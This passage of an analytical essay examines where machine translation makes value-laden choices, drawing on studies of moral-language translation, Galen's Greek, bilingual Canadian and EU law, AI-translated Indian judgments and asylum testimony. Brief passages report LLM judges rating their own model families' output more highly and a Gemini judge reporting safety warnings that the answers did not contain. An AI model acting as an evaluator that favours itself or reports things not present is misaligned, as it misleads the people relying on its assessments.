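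Stronger models help find translation errors. In the follow-up, Metzger used models that were generally stronger than the translation models to score each translation without seeing a human version. Reviewing the 10% of translations scored as riskiest caught 81.6% of the major errors in a test sample. Judges in the same class as the translation models did clearly worse. A stronger judge may know more Pali, but that does not make its preferred reading of a disputed line neutral.

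### Moral language in Polish

The best evidence that translation can preserve value-laden content comes from social media posts. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 51,744 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish, for about $200. The posts covered personal quarrels, US and French politics, protest movements and a hurricane. Trained annotators had already labelled the English originals using moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

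Skórski trained simple classifiers to detect each concern in the English posts and then in the Polish ones. If translation had removed the moral content, the Polish classifiers would have done much worse. The table shows how often each classifier scores a random post with the label above a random post without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect classifier would give 1.

| Moral concern | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
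|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

The losses are small, and a check with a more powerful classifier gave similar results. The English and Polish versions were also very similar when compared using an embedding model, with an average score of 0.889, compared with about 0.30 for unrelated pairs. For identifying which moral concerns people raise in a large collection of posts, translation looks close to mechanical.

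Authority had the largest gap, 0.047, in tweets about the slogan "All Lives Matter". Skórski attributes this to differences in how Poles express authority, not to bad translation, but did not test that explanation. A test would require Polish readers to label the translations, and none did. The experiment therefore shows that the Polish text retains enough clues to recover what English readers saw in the original. The scores would not show whether Polish readers see a different moral issue in the same post.

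The labels are also coarse. "He betrayed her" and "she betrayed him" both concern loyalty, so a translation could swap the culprit and the victim without changing the label.

One of Skórski's own examples shows what the categories miss. On a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, someone asked about "sleeping with her to break them up". The Polish version uses *przeleciałem ją*, which is closer to "I screwed her". The verb's ending also marks the writer as a man, which the quoted English does not specify. The moral concern is probably the same in both languages, but the coarser wording may lead readers to judge him more harshly.

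Skórski had tried to control such choices in advance by instructing Claude to preserve tone exactly, supplying Polish equivalents for common swearwords, and refining the instructions on samples of about 200 posts from each collection. The success is therefore partly due to a person who made many of the decisions beforehand, much as a client does in a translation brief.

Claude Sonnet also gave samples of the translations an average score of 8.9 out of 10. That score deserves less weight than the classifier results, because *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges tend to rate their own model families more highly. The size of the effect is uncertain. In *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a judge used inside a translation system scored the system's output 1.9 to 6.8 points higher than a separate judge did, though some of that gap may be due to the first judge being more lenient in general.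 *M-GATE* (2026) found only a small effect, mostly in one of three judges.

### What models do without instructions

Most people who use a translation program don't tell it what kind of translation they want. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) investigated what models do without that instruction, using sentences from classic novels in 12 translation directions. They asked models for an ordinary translation and for each of Newmark's two kinds, semantic (close to the author's meaning) and communicative (natural for its new readers). For most models, the ordinary translation was more similar to the semantic version.

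The Chinese saying 说曹操，曹操到 illustrates the difference. Word for word, it means "speak of Cao Cao, and Cao Cao arrives", referring to a famous warlord. "Speak of the devil" is used the same way in English but omits the warlord. Either translation can be correct, depending on its purpose.

The instructions had a modest effect. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a communicative translation, its average naturalness score rose from 4.61 to 4.94 out of 7, while its fidelity score fell from 5.10 to 4.94. GPT-5-nano gave these scores. Two professional bilingual annotators for each translation direction also scored a sample, but they agreed only moderately, so small differences mean little. The comparison between the ordinary and semantic versions did not depend on the scores, but it covered only single sentences from fiction.

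A default that stays close to the original suits a court better than it suits a tenant reading a landlord's letter. An institution that never specifies a purpose will get this default without having chosen it.

### Technical terms in Galen

A study of the Greek physician Galen gives reason to doubt that technical terms are the safest part of a translation, even though many have settled equivalents. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini translate 10 passages from each of two of Galen's works. *On Mixtures* explains a theory of the body and has two recent English translations. The other, a collection of drug recipes, had never appeared in English.

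At least two experts reviewed each of the 60 translations, without knowing which model had produced it, and agreed on every error and its severity. They then calculated a score:

score = 100 − 100 × (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors) / number of words

*On Mixtures* averaged 95.2 and the drug recipes 79.9. Of the 62 critical errors, 57 were in the recipes, and 40 of those came from just two passages full of ingredients. Without those two, the recipes averaged 91.4. The models translated Galen's reasoning and common technical words such as *krasis*, "mixture", well, but failed on rare ones, especially the names of minerals and plants.

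The researchers measured rarity as the share of a passage's vocabulary that appears fewer than 50 times, or not at all, in a 10-million-word collection of ancient Greek. Rarity was over 40% in the two worst passages and below 25% in all the others. Across the ten recipe passages, rarity and quality had a correlation of −0.97, but this weakened to −0.71 without the two extremes. Counting rare words is an easy way to find passages that are likely to be translated badly, but it doesn't predict exactly how bad a translation will be.

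Some of the mistranslated words, such as *elelisphakos* (sage), have plain English equivalents. Mistranslating these is an error, and models newer than the 2025 versions in this study may well avoid it. Other words, such as *chalkitis*, a copper compound, have no agreed technical meaning, so a translator who puts a modern name in the recipe is making an interpretive judgment. The line between these groups isn't always clear, even to specialists. Zainaldin and colleagues list the plant name *melanthion* among the words with unambiguous equivalents, but also among those whose ancient and modern meanings may differ.

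Terminology was also a problem in the Pali audit, where religious terms accounted for 85 of the 338 errors. In the Galen translations, the models usually preserved the argument, and an expert was needed most for the vocabulary. An institution that assigns the vocabulary to a model and the argument to a person may therefore have the two roles reversed.

Terms are safe when somebody has already settled the equivalent, as with the EU's hazard labels, and the system reliably uses it. Reliable use needs separate checking, because Yuan and colleagues found that models sometimes picked the right equivalent for a cultural term in a multiple-choice question but still translated the sentence containing it badly. Automatic scores may also miss bad translations. ChatGPT's version of one recipe passage had 13 critical errors and an expert score of 0, but its COMET score was 73 out of 100, close to the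 average of 76 for all the recipes.

When the meaning of a Greek word is unsettled, specialists often keep the Greek term and may add their best guess in brackets. Zainaldin and colleagues suggest instructing models to do the same, which would let readers see where the translator was guessing.

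## Laws written in two languages and judgments translated by AI

The English and French versions of a Canadian law are both the law and have equal authority, so whoever picks a French word is helping to decide what the law is. Someone who doubts the French can read the English, but can't treat it as the original, as a scholar checking a translation of Galen can treat the Greek. AI translations of court judgments, by contrast, usually have no legal force, and courts treat that as a safeguard.

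### Equally authentic texts

Versions of a law in different languages are equally authentic when each has full legal force. Canada's Constitution Act of 1867 required Parliament to publish its laws in English and French, and the Charter of Rights and Freedoms of 1982 makes both versions equally authoritative. Sullivan (2010) points out in *Some Problems with the Shared Meaning Rule as Formulated in R v Daoust* that publishing a law in two languages does not logically require giving both versions equal authority. A country could instead publish one binding text and an official translation. Canada gives both texts the same status so that people who read only one language can rely on the version they read.

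This works only if the two versions contain the same rule, and sometimes they don't. Canadian courts deal with the differences through the shared meaning rule, a presumption that the legislature intended whatever meaning the versions have in common. Sullivan describes three steps:

1. Read both versions and see whether they differ.
2. If they do, look for a meaning that they share.
3. Check that meaning against other evidence of what the legislature intended, such as the law's purpose and history.

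If the versions share no meaning, the presumption drops out and the court relies on the other evidence alone.

The second step is easy when one version is ambiguous and the other is clear. Canada's Criminal Code once made it an offence to possess "any instrument for house-breaking". That could mean a tool designed for breaking into houses, or any tool a burglar could use, such as an ordinary screwdriver. The French version said *un instrument pouvant servir aux effractions de maisons*, an instrument capable of being used for house-breaking. Only the second reading of the English fits the French, so that is the shared meaning. A second authentic version of the Chinese sentence about the old man would help in the same way if its grammar showed who helped whom.

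The step is harder when both versions are clear but one covers more than the other. Let *E* be the set of acts that the English version covers and *F* the set that the French version covers. The shared meaning is their overlap:

shared meaning = *E* ∩ *F*

If every act in *F* is also in *E*, the overlap is simply *F*. The narrower version wins, whichever language it is in.

### The pawnshop case

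The owner and the manager of a pawnshop in Quebec bought goods from an undercover police officer, believing they were stolen. Prosecutors charged them with laundering the proceeds of crime. The trial court convicted them, an appeal court acquitted them, and the prosecutors appealed to the Supreme Court of Canada. Its decision, *R. v. Daoust (C.) et al* (2004), depended on a few words that appeared in only one language version of the law.

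The English version of the offence covered anyone who "uses, transfers the possession of, sends or delivers" property, or does several other listed things with it, intending to conceal or convert it and knowing or believing that it came from crime. The list ended with a catch-all, "or otherwise deals with". The French version also listed acts (*utilise, enlève, envoie, livre* and so on) but had no catch-all. It included the phrase *de quelque façon que ce soit*, "in any way whatever", but that phrase describes how someone might do one of the listed acts and doesn't add another act to the list.

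The judges found that neither version was ambiguous. They therefore took the narrower one, the French, as the shared meaning. The prosecutors then had to show that buying stolen goods was on the list. They had accused the men of a "transfer of possession", but the judges held that only the person who has an object and passes it on can transfer it. Since a buyer receives the object, the judges upheld the acquittals.

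Sullivan reads the English version as covering the purchase, because buying the goods would have counted as "otherwise dealing with" them. The choice of version did not entirely decide the case, since the prosecutors had specifically alleged a transfer and the judges refused to let them change the accusation on appeal. But once the judges had set aside the catch-all phrase about other dealings, none of the remaining words clearly applied to a buyer.

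The judges concluded from the law's history that Parliament had meant to punish every kind of dealing, as the English version did, and that the French version was narrower because of an error or omission. In a passage that Sullivan quotes, they wrote that "Parliament did not achieve what it intended". They still applied the French version, reasoning that an accused person could not know the limits of the law if courts were free to rewrite a clear text.

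A reviewer who finds an omission in an ordinary translation restores the missing words. Here the country's highest court found the omission and worked out what the missing words should have been, but enforced the text without them. The French version was already law, so the drafting mistake had changed what counted as a crime.

### Who bears the cost of a difference

Sullivan, who worked for nine years in the branch of Canada's Justice Department that drafts federal laws, thinks the court reached the right result for the wrong reason. Readers of an ambiguous version can see that they need to look further. But when two clear versions conflict, the people who relied on the one a court rejects had no warning that they needed to check the other.

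One of Sullivan's examples is a tariff on imported "lobster", which in French applied to *homard*. English speakers also call some clawless species "lobster", but a *homard* always has claws. A Canadian fisher who read the English version might invest in catching clawless lobsters, expecting the tariff to keep foreign ones expensive, and would lose money if a court adopted the French meaning. A competitor who read the French version and stayed with clawed lobsters would miss an opportunity if the court adopted the English meaning. The narrower meaning is no more likely to be what Parliament wanted, so Sullivan sees no reason to presume it.

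She would have courts go straight to the law's purpose and context in these cases, and generally make the state bear the consequences of its own mistake. That favours the narrower version of a criminal law, which is why she agrees with the acquittals, and the broader version of a law that gives people benefits. If the English version of a carer's allowance covered anyone who looks after a relative and the French covered only carers who live with the relative, automatically preferring the overlap would take money from people who had read the law correctly. A speaker in a parliamentary committee in June 2024 said that differences between the versions of criminal laws were "not uncommon", and that the version more favourable to the accused prevails, but only in criminal law (openparliament.ca, 2024).

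When judges decide which version should prevail, they therefore also decide who bears the loss. The translator or drafter created the difference between the versions, and judges settle it by a rule that reflects their own priorities.

Experts may even disagree about whether the two versions differ. In 2009 the Supreme Court of Canada considered a law listing the grounds on which a court "may" overturn an official's decision. The French version used *sont prises*, "are taken", and Canadian law presumes that a French verb in the present tense imposes a duty. The majority saw a conflict between permission and obligation, and decided in favour of permission. Sullivan thinks there was no conflict, because both versions only list the grounds. This matters for practical separation because an institution might want software that only flags differences between two versions, and in cases like this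 one nobody could say for certain whether a flag was right.

### Butter coupons and the European Union

European judges faced a similar problem in a case about discounted butter. In February 1969 the European Commission allowed member states to sell surplus butter at a reduced price to people on welfare, who would pay with coupons. The German and Dutch versions of the decision required each coupon to be issued in the holder's name. The French version required a *bon individualisé* and the Italian version a *buono individualizzato*, meaning a coupon that could be traced to one person, for example by a number.

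Germany required each coupon to have a stub with the holder's name and address, and shopkeepers could accept the coupon only if the stub was still attached. Erich Stauder, who received benefits as a disabled war victim, objected to having to reveal his name to a shopkeeper to buy butter. Choosing between "named" and "individual" required a value judgment, because it meant weighing the privacy of people on welfare against the prevention of fraud. The Commission argued that a name on the coupon discouraged abuse.

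In *Erich Stauder v City of Ulm, Sozialamt* (1969), the European Court of Justice refused to consider one language version in isolation. It held that the most liberal reading should prevail if it still achieved the decision's aims, and that the decision could not have been meant to impose stricter duties in some countries than in others. The drafting history supported this reading. A committee had agreed to drop a requirement that the coupon come from a card identifying the buyer, but according to the Commission, somebody then forgot to correct the German and Dutch texts. Stauder's victory was limited, because the court ruled that the decision neither required nor forbade names, which left Germany free to use them.

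A coupon with a name on it is one kind of individual coupon, so the German version is narrower. A Canadian court following the pawnshop case would have started from the name requirement and then asked whether other evidence was strong enough to displace it. The European judges started from the decision's purpose and reached the broader meaning. Sullivan's approach to laws that give benefits would also lead to the broader meaning.

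The European Court of Justice's *Srl CILFIT v Ministero Della Sanita* (1982) turned comparison into a general principle. The case concerned when a national court may interpret European law without referring the question to the European judges. They noted that all the language versions are equally authentic, and concluded that interpreting a provision "involves a comparison of the different language versions". With *n* languages, the number of pairs to compare is:

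*n*(*n* − 1)/2

The number of language pairs has grown from six in 1969, when there were four languages, to 276 now that the EU has 24. *The duty to compare language versions of EU law* (Van der Jeught, 2026) explains that the court has since relaxed this requirement. Under a 2021 ruling, even a country's highest court need not examine every version, though it must take account of differences it knows about.

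### Trusting the version you can read

Ordinary people cannot compare 24 texts, and Van der Jeught shows that the court has treated them inconsistently when their own version turns out to be wrong. Dirk Endendijk, a Dutch farmer, tied up his calves with rope. The Dutch version of an EU directive regulated the use of *kettingen* (chains), while other versions used more general words, such as "tether" in English. The European judges ruled in 2008 that any kind of tether counted, so Endendijk had broken the law even though he had read the Dutch version correctly. The Dutch court found him guilty but imposed no penalty, partly because the rule had only become clear through his case. The Dutch version still said *kettingen* until 2015.

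Two Romanian companies fared better in 2025. An EU regulation restricted the aid that firms in financial difficulty could receive, but exempted small firms that had existed for "less than" three years. The Romanian version used "at least" instead, which reversed the exemption. The two companies were 13 and 18 years old, and each received a grant worth about €1,945. After the Commission corrected the Romanian text, the authorities demanded the money back. The European judges held that the correction applied retroactively, but let the companies keep the money. The companies had no duty to check other language versions when nothing in the Romanian looked unclear, and the authorities had approved the grants.

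The third case concerns a translation without legal force. When the Czech Republic joined the EU in 2004, the EU had not yet officially published all its laws in Czech, although unofficial translations were available online. Czech customs officers fined a wine importer, Skoma-Lux, under one of these laws. The company had long experience of international trade and probably knew the rule, but the European judges ruled in 2007 that a state cannot enforce an EU regulation against people if the EU has not officially published it in that state's language, even if an unofficial translation is available.

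### Can one text match another?

In *Legal Bilingualism* (1997), Roderick Macdonald, a law professor at McGill University in Montreal, adopted the critic George Steiner's view that "all translation is an act of interpretation". He doubted that lawyers could ever translate terms one-to-one, even apparently simple ones such as *contract* and *offer*, because a bilingual dictionary cannot capture a term's whole legal meaning.

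Part of the difficulty comes from differences between legal traditions. Most of Canada uses the common law, while Quebec's private law follows French civil law. The English version of a statute may refer to a *mortgage* and the French version to a *hypothèque*. Both secure a loan against property, but a traditional common-law mortgage transferred ownership to the lender until the borrower repaid, while a *hypothèque* leaves ownership with the borrower. So a translator who pairs the two words makes an assumption about the law as well as the language.

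Macdonald also disputed that courts should look for the meaning that both versions share, because the clearer version may be the less faithful one and each may capture only part of the rule. He still believed that comparing two versions helps lawyers see what a rule involves, and he criticised writers who thought that the common law could exist only in English.

Macdonald's argument is less useful for deciding which translations need a person's judgment, because he regarded all communication as translation, including a conversation between two English speakers. On that view, the welfare clerk interprets the neighbour's letter whether it is in Chinese or English, and the weather forecast needs interpreting too. The pawnshop and butter cases are stronger evidence because each involves specific words, two clearly different results, and a person with a stake in which result prevailed.

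### The case for careful drafting

People who write bilingual laws have answered Macdonald in practice by trying to prevent the differences. Canadian officials used to write most federal laws in English and then translate them. Macdonald records that since the mid-1980s they have generally used co-drafting, in which an English and a French drafter work from the same instructions and produce two originals. Each drafter can point out when the other's sentence has a meaning that their own lacks.

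Settled terminology removes many of the remaining choices. Justice Canada's *Bijuralism in Canada* describes a policy, approved in 1995, under which each language version of a federal law must reflect the legal system in force in each province and territory. The department also publishes terminology records for lawyers. Once officials agree on how to express *mortgage* in both languages for common-law and civil-law readers, later drafters can look up the agreed terms, as a translator copies the official wording of a chemical hazard label.

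*Multilingualism and Multijuralism* goes further and presents having several versions of a law as an advantage. It distinguishes a strong form, in which all versions are equally authentic, from a weak form, in which one authentic text has official translations. Translating a law helps to clarify it under either form. Under the strong form, readers can also pin down the meaning by comparing the versions, as with the housebreaking tools, where the French resolved an ambiguity in the English.

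The evidence partly supports this optimism. Officials can correct errors, and the Romanian text now matches the others. But errors can go unnoticed for a long time, as that one did for six years. Co-drafting doesn't always prevent them either. Parliament passed the laundering offence in 1988, after co-drafting had become the federal practice, and the French version still lacked the catch-all. Van der Jeught knew of no general count of how often EU laws need correcting, but cites research on consolidated texts, which incorporate later changes into the original law. Corrections accounted for 40% of the consolidated versions of directives and 36% of those of regulations, and nearly all of these corrections concerned particular languages. Many were probably trivial, and the figures don't measure the share of laws that contain a mistake, but they suggest that discrepancies are routine when laws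 are made in 24 languages.

When a translation has legal force, translating is part of making law, because the chosen words become the rule that courts apply. This is true even of routine phrases and the translator's mistakes. It doesn't mean that every word in a bilingual statute involves a value-laden choice. Most words in the laundering offence caused no dispute.

### AI in the drafting of binding texts

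AI already contributes to texts of this kind. Biel (2026), in *AI Literacy for Legal Translation*, cites a 2023 survey of 474 people at 24 institutions, about 80% of whom used neural machine translation for legal work. The European Commission has its own system, eTranslation. Translators at these institutions treat the output as a suggestion. They rely mainly on databases of earlier approved translations and use machine output selectively when a document will be legally binding.

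The machine's suggestion has no legal force until a translator accepts it and a legislature or other authority adopts the text. But a translator can consider a choice only if they notice it. If a system picks one of two possible translations of an open phrase and the translator sees nothing wrong with the sentence, that choice becomes law even though the people who approved it never considered the alternative. Biel warns that fluent output makes this more likely by creating an "illusion of quality".

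This is a risk of drafting in general. The Romanian regulation dates from 2014, before neural translation was in use, and Van der Jeught notes that EU staff usually draft laws in English and then translate them into the other languages under severe time pressure. AI might reduce such mistakes. Software can easily compare 276 pairs of texts, which is tedious for people, and a current language model would very likely notice that 23 versions have "less than three years" and one has "at least". Limiting a system to finding differences, and having lawyers decide what to do about them, would be a sensible use of scoping. The system would miss mistakes shared by all the versions, and would sometimes flag a pair such as "may" and *sont prises*, where the lawyers disagree.

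### Hindi judgments in India

Courts use AI differently when they translate judgments. The judge has already decided the case and written the judgment in English, and the translation lets people read it in another language. This is the weak form of multilingualism, in which only one text is authentic.

India has adopted AI translation of judgments on a very large scale. In October 2026 the High Court in Allahabad, which serves the more than 200 million people of the state of Uttar Pradesh, translated its 100,000th judgment into Hindi. LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Makes 1 Lakh Judgments Available In Hindi* (2026) reported that the court offers the translations for free ("1 lakh" means 100,000). The court's SUVAS Cell handles this work. SUVAS, short for Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software ("Vidhik Anuvaad" means "legal translation"), is the translation software that India's Supreme Court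 introduced in 2019.

India's higher courts work in English by default, and a translation does not replace the judgment. The Supreme Court has said in a notice attached to its translated judgments that the translation is there to help the parties understand the decision, and that the English version is authentic and governs its enforcement. This institutional separation lets software choose the Hindi words while the judge's English text remains the decision.

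How much a human checks the translation matters more to the reader than the notice does. LiveLaw describes the translations as AI-assisted, which could mean anything from a full revision by a legal translator to a quick look for obvious faults. A full revision would be expensive. If each judgment took two hours, revising 100,000 of them would take more than 100 people working full-time for a year. A court that can't afford this might concentrate its checking on the paragraphs that set out what someone must do and by when.

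A system that translates legal English by ordinary usage can make mistakes. When an Indian court writes "leave granted", it is giving someone permission to appeal, but such a system could translate the phrase into Hindi as permission to take a holiday. A good system with a legal glossary should avoid this error. Other phrases, such as a direction to decide a matter "expeditiously", leave more room for judgment. A translator can choose a Hindi word that suggests urgency or one that suggests only reasonable speed, and that choice may affect whether a person waiting for a pension expects a decision in weeks or in months.

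### Human review in American courts

The Superior Court in Orange County, California, has a tool with more explicit human checks. According to the State Justice Institute's *Navigating AI in Court Translation*, the court adapted a commercial product to legal terminology, began with Spanish and Vietnamese, and hired certified translators and interpreters to control the quality. The institute reports better accuracy, lower costs and faster cases, but gives no figures. *Machine Translation: Considerations and Cautions for Courts* (Spulak, 2025), written for the National Center for State Courts, recommends the same basic approach, in which a professional reviews a machine-translated draft.

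Spulak advises courts never to use machine translation alone for hearings or for legal and procedural information, though it may be acceptable for short, simple exchanges outside the courtroom. The evidence includes a 2021 study of Google's translations of hospital discharge instructions, which found 94% accuracy in Spanish, 82% in Chinese and 55% in Armenian. Systems have improved greatly since then, so these figures are a poor guide to error rates in late 2026. But as Spulak explains, a translation that gives the wrong date for a hearing can still cause someone to miss it and face arrest or lose the case by default.

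The American position on disclaimers is stricter than India's. Spulak cites 2011 guidance from the US Justice Department that strongly discouraged relying on machine translation "even if a disclaimer is added" and recommended that a qualified professional review the text. Federal civil rights law requires courts that receive federal money to give people with limited English the same information as everyone else, and a disclaimer on a faulty translation does not provide that information.

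Professional reviewers also need the skills to check a translation, and many people who use these tools are not translators. A bilingual lawyer may know the law well and still miss a change of emphasis that a trained translator would catch. A 2026 survey of how Canadian legal professionals use machine translation and AI concluded that human expertise and fair treatment of both languages should be central to any responsible use, especially by non-translators. Biel cites the survey among research on why legal translation has adopted AI more slowly than other fields. The reasons include worries about confidentiality and accountability.

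Even a careful reviewer will correct errors more reliably than choices between possible readings. If the English allows two Hindi readings and the draft contains one of them, the reviewer has no error to correct. They would have to notice the second reading, then add a note or ask the judge. The judge is usually available, so a court could resolve many ambiguities by asking, and might improve the English judgment as a result.

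### When readers have only the translation

In some situations, institutional separation works as intended, and denying authority to a translation does protect people. Skoma-Lux escaped its fine because the Czech text had no official status. If an Indian official enforces an English judgment by following the English text, a mistake in the Hindi version cannot change what the official does.

The person who has to obey the judgment may be unable to read the English original. In India's 2011 census, only about one person in ten reported speaking English. Suppose a court orders a tenant to leave a house but allows six months, on condition that the tenant files a written promise to leave, and does so within two weeks. The Hindi translation makes the promise sound optional, and the tenant doesn't file it. The landlord can then ask for an immediate eviction, and the official who carries it out will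 be applying the English judgment correctly.

The translation greatly influenced the tenant, especially one who reads only Hindi and has no lawyer, but it did not influence the official. The notice about the English version reduces that influence only if it leads the tenant to get help. People who read the notice learn that the translation could be wrong, but not where, and those who can't read the original can't check it themselves. A party with a good lawyer is much better protected, because the lawyer can read the English order and point out the deadline.

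A notice can also leave readers worse off than if the translation were binding. The Romanian companies kept their grants partly because they had relied on an official version that appeared clear. A tenant who relied on an unofficial translation would have a weaker argument, since the court had warned that only the English counted. The warning prevents a mistranslation from becoming law, as the French omission did in the pawnshop case, but it makes the reader, rather than the state, bear the consequences of the mistake.

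Translated judgments may affect later cases too. Trial courts in Uttar Pradesh work largely in Hindi, and lawyers there cite the High Court's decisions. If a trial judge reads a precedent in Hindi and adopts its wording without checking the English, the software's choice of words becomes part of how the law is applied. A researcher could test for this by finding places where the Hindi and English versions of a cited precedent differ and recording which version the trial judge followed. The reverse problem arises when an official reads only a translation of what someone said, as in many asylum claims.

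These risks should be weighed against what people had before. Without AI, most of these readers would have had an English judgment and someone's summary of it, because human translators would not have produced 100,000 Hindi judgments for free distribution. A lawyer's summary has no legal authority either, and may leave out more than the AI translation does. A litigant with a Hindi text can at least ask the lawyer why the summary differs from the translation.

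Courts can keep most of that benefit while taking more responsibility for the result. Spulak recommends telling people when a text comes from a machine and giving them a way to complain about problems it causes. A court could also print the English order beside the Hindi one, have a person check every deadline and condition, and extend deadlines for anyone misled by its translation. The Dutch court did something similar for Endendijk when it applied the directive's correct meaning but declined to punish him for relying on the Dutch text.

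## Translated testimony in asylum claims

People who apply for asylum often have little evidence except their own account, which officials usually judge in translation. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects anyone with a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as religion or political opinion, but someone beaten by police in a cell rarely has a document to prove it. Officials therefore look for signs that the applicant is telling the truth, and one of the main ones is whether the story stays the same each time.

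### How a word becomes an inconsistency

In Britain, an applicant has a short screening interview, then a longer one that may come months or years later. If the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, refuses the claim, the applicant can usually appeal to a tribunal, where a lawyer may submit a written statement and a medical report. *Interpretation, Translation, and Confusion in Refugee Status Determination Procedures* (Good, 2025) describes how a Home Office representative typically cross-examines the applicant at the hearing for an hour or two, largely to find differences between the accounts. Each stage normally has its own interpreter, so five or more people may have put the applicant's words into English.

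Good, an anthropologist who reads Tamil, watched a Tamil man tell a tribunal that he had reached Colombo on 21 September 1999. The representative pointed out that the record of his interview gave the month as August. The man agreed that it was August, went back to September, and finally said he must have forgotten. Good attributes the discrepancy to the Tamil month of Avani, which runs from mid-August to mid-September. If the man had said "Avani" each time, one interpreter could correctly have translated it as August and another as September.

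Other Tamil words cause the same problem. The word *kal* means both foot and leg, so a torture victim's account of his wounds may not seem to match his scars. In another case, the Home Office disbelieved a 14-year-old partly because he couldn't say whether his uncle was on his mother's or his father's side. Tamil has no general word for "uncle", and whichever of three narrower terms the boy used would have shown how the man was related to him, but that information was lost when the term was translated as "uncle".

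A little arithmetic shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a word has two acceptable English equivalents, and each interpreter independently chooses the first with probability *q*. The chance that all *k* interpreters choose the same one is:

*q*ᵏ + (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If *q* is 0.8, five interpreters all agree 33% of the time. In the other 67% of cases, the English record contains a discrepancy even though the applicant used the same word every time.

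Discrepancies introduced by translation also make real contradictions weaker evidence of lying. If 40% of liars and 10% of truthful applicants contradict themselves about some detail, liars are four times as likely to do so. If interpreters independently introduce a contradiction in half of all cases, the figures become 70% and 55%, and the ratio falls to about 1.3. An official who ignores the discrepancies interpreters introduce will treat a contradiction as far stronger evidence than it is.

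A single translation program with a fixed default could reduce this problem, because it would write "August" every time. But the advantage would disappear if the Home Office changed models between the interview and the appeal. It would also disappear if a program translated the written statement and a person interpreted the interview, as seems to have happened in an Afghan woman's case in the United States.

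### "I" and "we"

Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) tells the woman's story through Uma Mirkhail, a translator with Respond Crisis Translation, a network of translators who work with migrants. The woman, who spoke Pashto, said in her interviews that she had gone through an event alone, but her written application seemed to say that others were with her. A US court rejected her claim because of the difference. When Mirkhail reviewed the documents in 2020, she found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

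On this account, the tool made an error. Pashto distinguishes "I" from "we" as clearly as English does, so a competent translator would have had nothing to decide. The case would be harder if the woman had said "we" herself. Persian speakers sometimes say *mā* ("we") out of modesty when they mean "I", and a translator then has to work out from the context how many people were present.

A second version of the story involves a different language. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an anonymous translator described a "recent" case in which a judge rejected a claim after a machine translated "I" as "we" from Dari, the Afghan variety of Persian. There may have been two cases, or people may have remembered one case differently. A third account, Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*, adds that the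 machine changed every "I" in the woman's affidavit and that she won after the organisation's translators stepped in. None of the three accounts names the program or quotes the court's decision, so readers cannot check whether the pronoun alone decided the case.

### "Mi jefe"

The same article by Respond describes a woman who sought asylum after domestic violence and said that *mi jefe* had abused her. *Jefe* usually means "boss", but is also colloquial for "father", which is what she meant. AI translated it as "my boss", and she was at first denied asylum. Futurism, a technology news site, traces the story to a Guardian interview with Ariel Koren, Respond's founder, who once worked at Google Translate.

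Whether this was an error depends on what other text the program had. *Mi jefe me pegaba* could mean "my boss used to hit me" or "my father used to hit me", and a translator given only that sentence has to guess or ask. If the rest of her statement mentioned her mother or her childhood home, "boss" was an error, because a competent translator would have written "father". A statement about domestic violence probably contained such clues, and a good current model given all of it would very likely use them. But the published accounts don't include her statement, so this is a guess.

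When a lawyer drafts a statement in English for a witness who doesn't understand English, British tribunals require an interpreter to read it back in the witness's language. This check might not have revealed the problem with "my boss", just as it might not have with the Persian pronouns, because an interpreter would naturally translate the phrase as *mi jefe*. The problem with the Tamil boy's "uncle" would be easier to catch, because the interpreter would have to choose one of the three Tamil terms and might choose the wrong one.

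Both American stories come from people at one organisation, Respond, which provides human translation and refuses to use machine translation. Respond has seen files that outsiders haven't, but it has an interest in the conclusion. One of its translators told Rest of World that relying on machines would make at least 40% of asylum decisions for Afghans incorrect, but this was a prediction that wasn't based on a count. Rest of World wrote that it was hard to tell how common machine translation was in the immigration system. The cases establish that a changed word can plausibly cause a claim to fail, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens, especially with the much better systems of late 2026.

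### Tests in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish

In 2025, Respond also worked with Taraaz, a nonprofit that researches technology and human rights, on a more systematic study of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes how the researchers asked the models the kinds of questions refugees ask about health care, asylum procedure, school enrolment and digital surveillance. They asked in English and in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. Eight of Respond's linguists then made 655 evaluations of the answers.

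All three models' answers were less accurate and less useful in the other languages than in English, with the largest gaps in Kurdish and Pashto. Some of the Kurdish was nonsense. In one Farsi conversation, a model advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy, which could expose the person to the government they had fled. In another scenario, an undocumented person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss asked for help. Every non-English answer offered herbal remedies, while in English, Gemini sometimes declined to list them and recommended medical care.

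Despite the article's title, the study tested chatbots' answers to questions, not translations of testimony. Its most dangerous examples support limiting AI to translation, since a system that only translated the refugee's question for a qualified adviser would not have recommended the embassy. The results in Kurdish and Pashto are still a warning about translation, because a model that writes nonsense in Kurdish can't be trusted to translate into it. They are weaker evidence about translation from Kurdish into English, which is what an asylum official needs, since models often understand a language better than they write it.

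The researchers also had a Gemini-based judge evaluate the same answers. The linguists found disparities in tone and empathy in 241 cases, compared with the judge's 159. The judge also reported safety warnings that the answers did not contain. When asked whether an answer was fair, the linguists often chose "unsure", but the judge never did in 655 evaluations. This matters for practical separation, because a program that never answers "unsure" will not hand anything over to a person. The models are now old, and Mistral Small and Gemini 2.5 Flash were built to be cheap, so an institution should repeat the test before drawing conclusions about the system it plans to use.

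### What British judges do with disputed words

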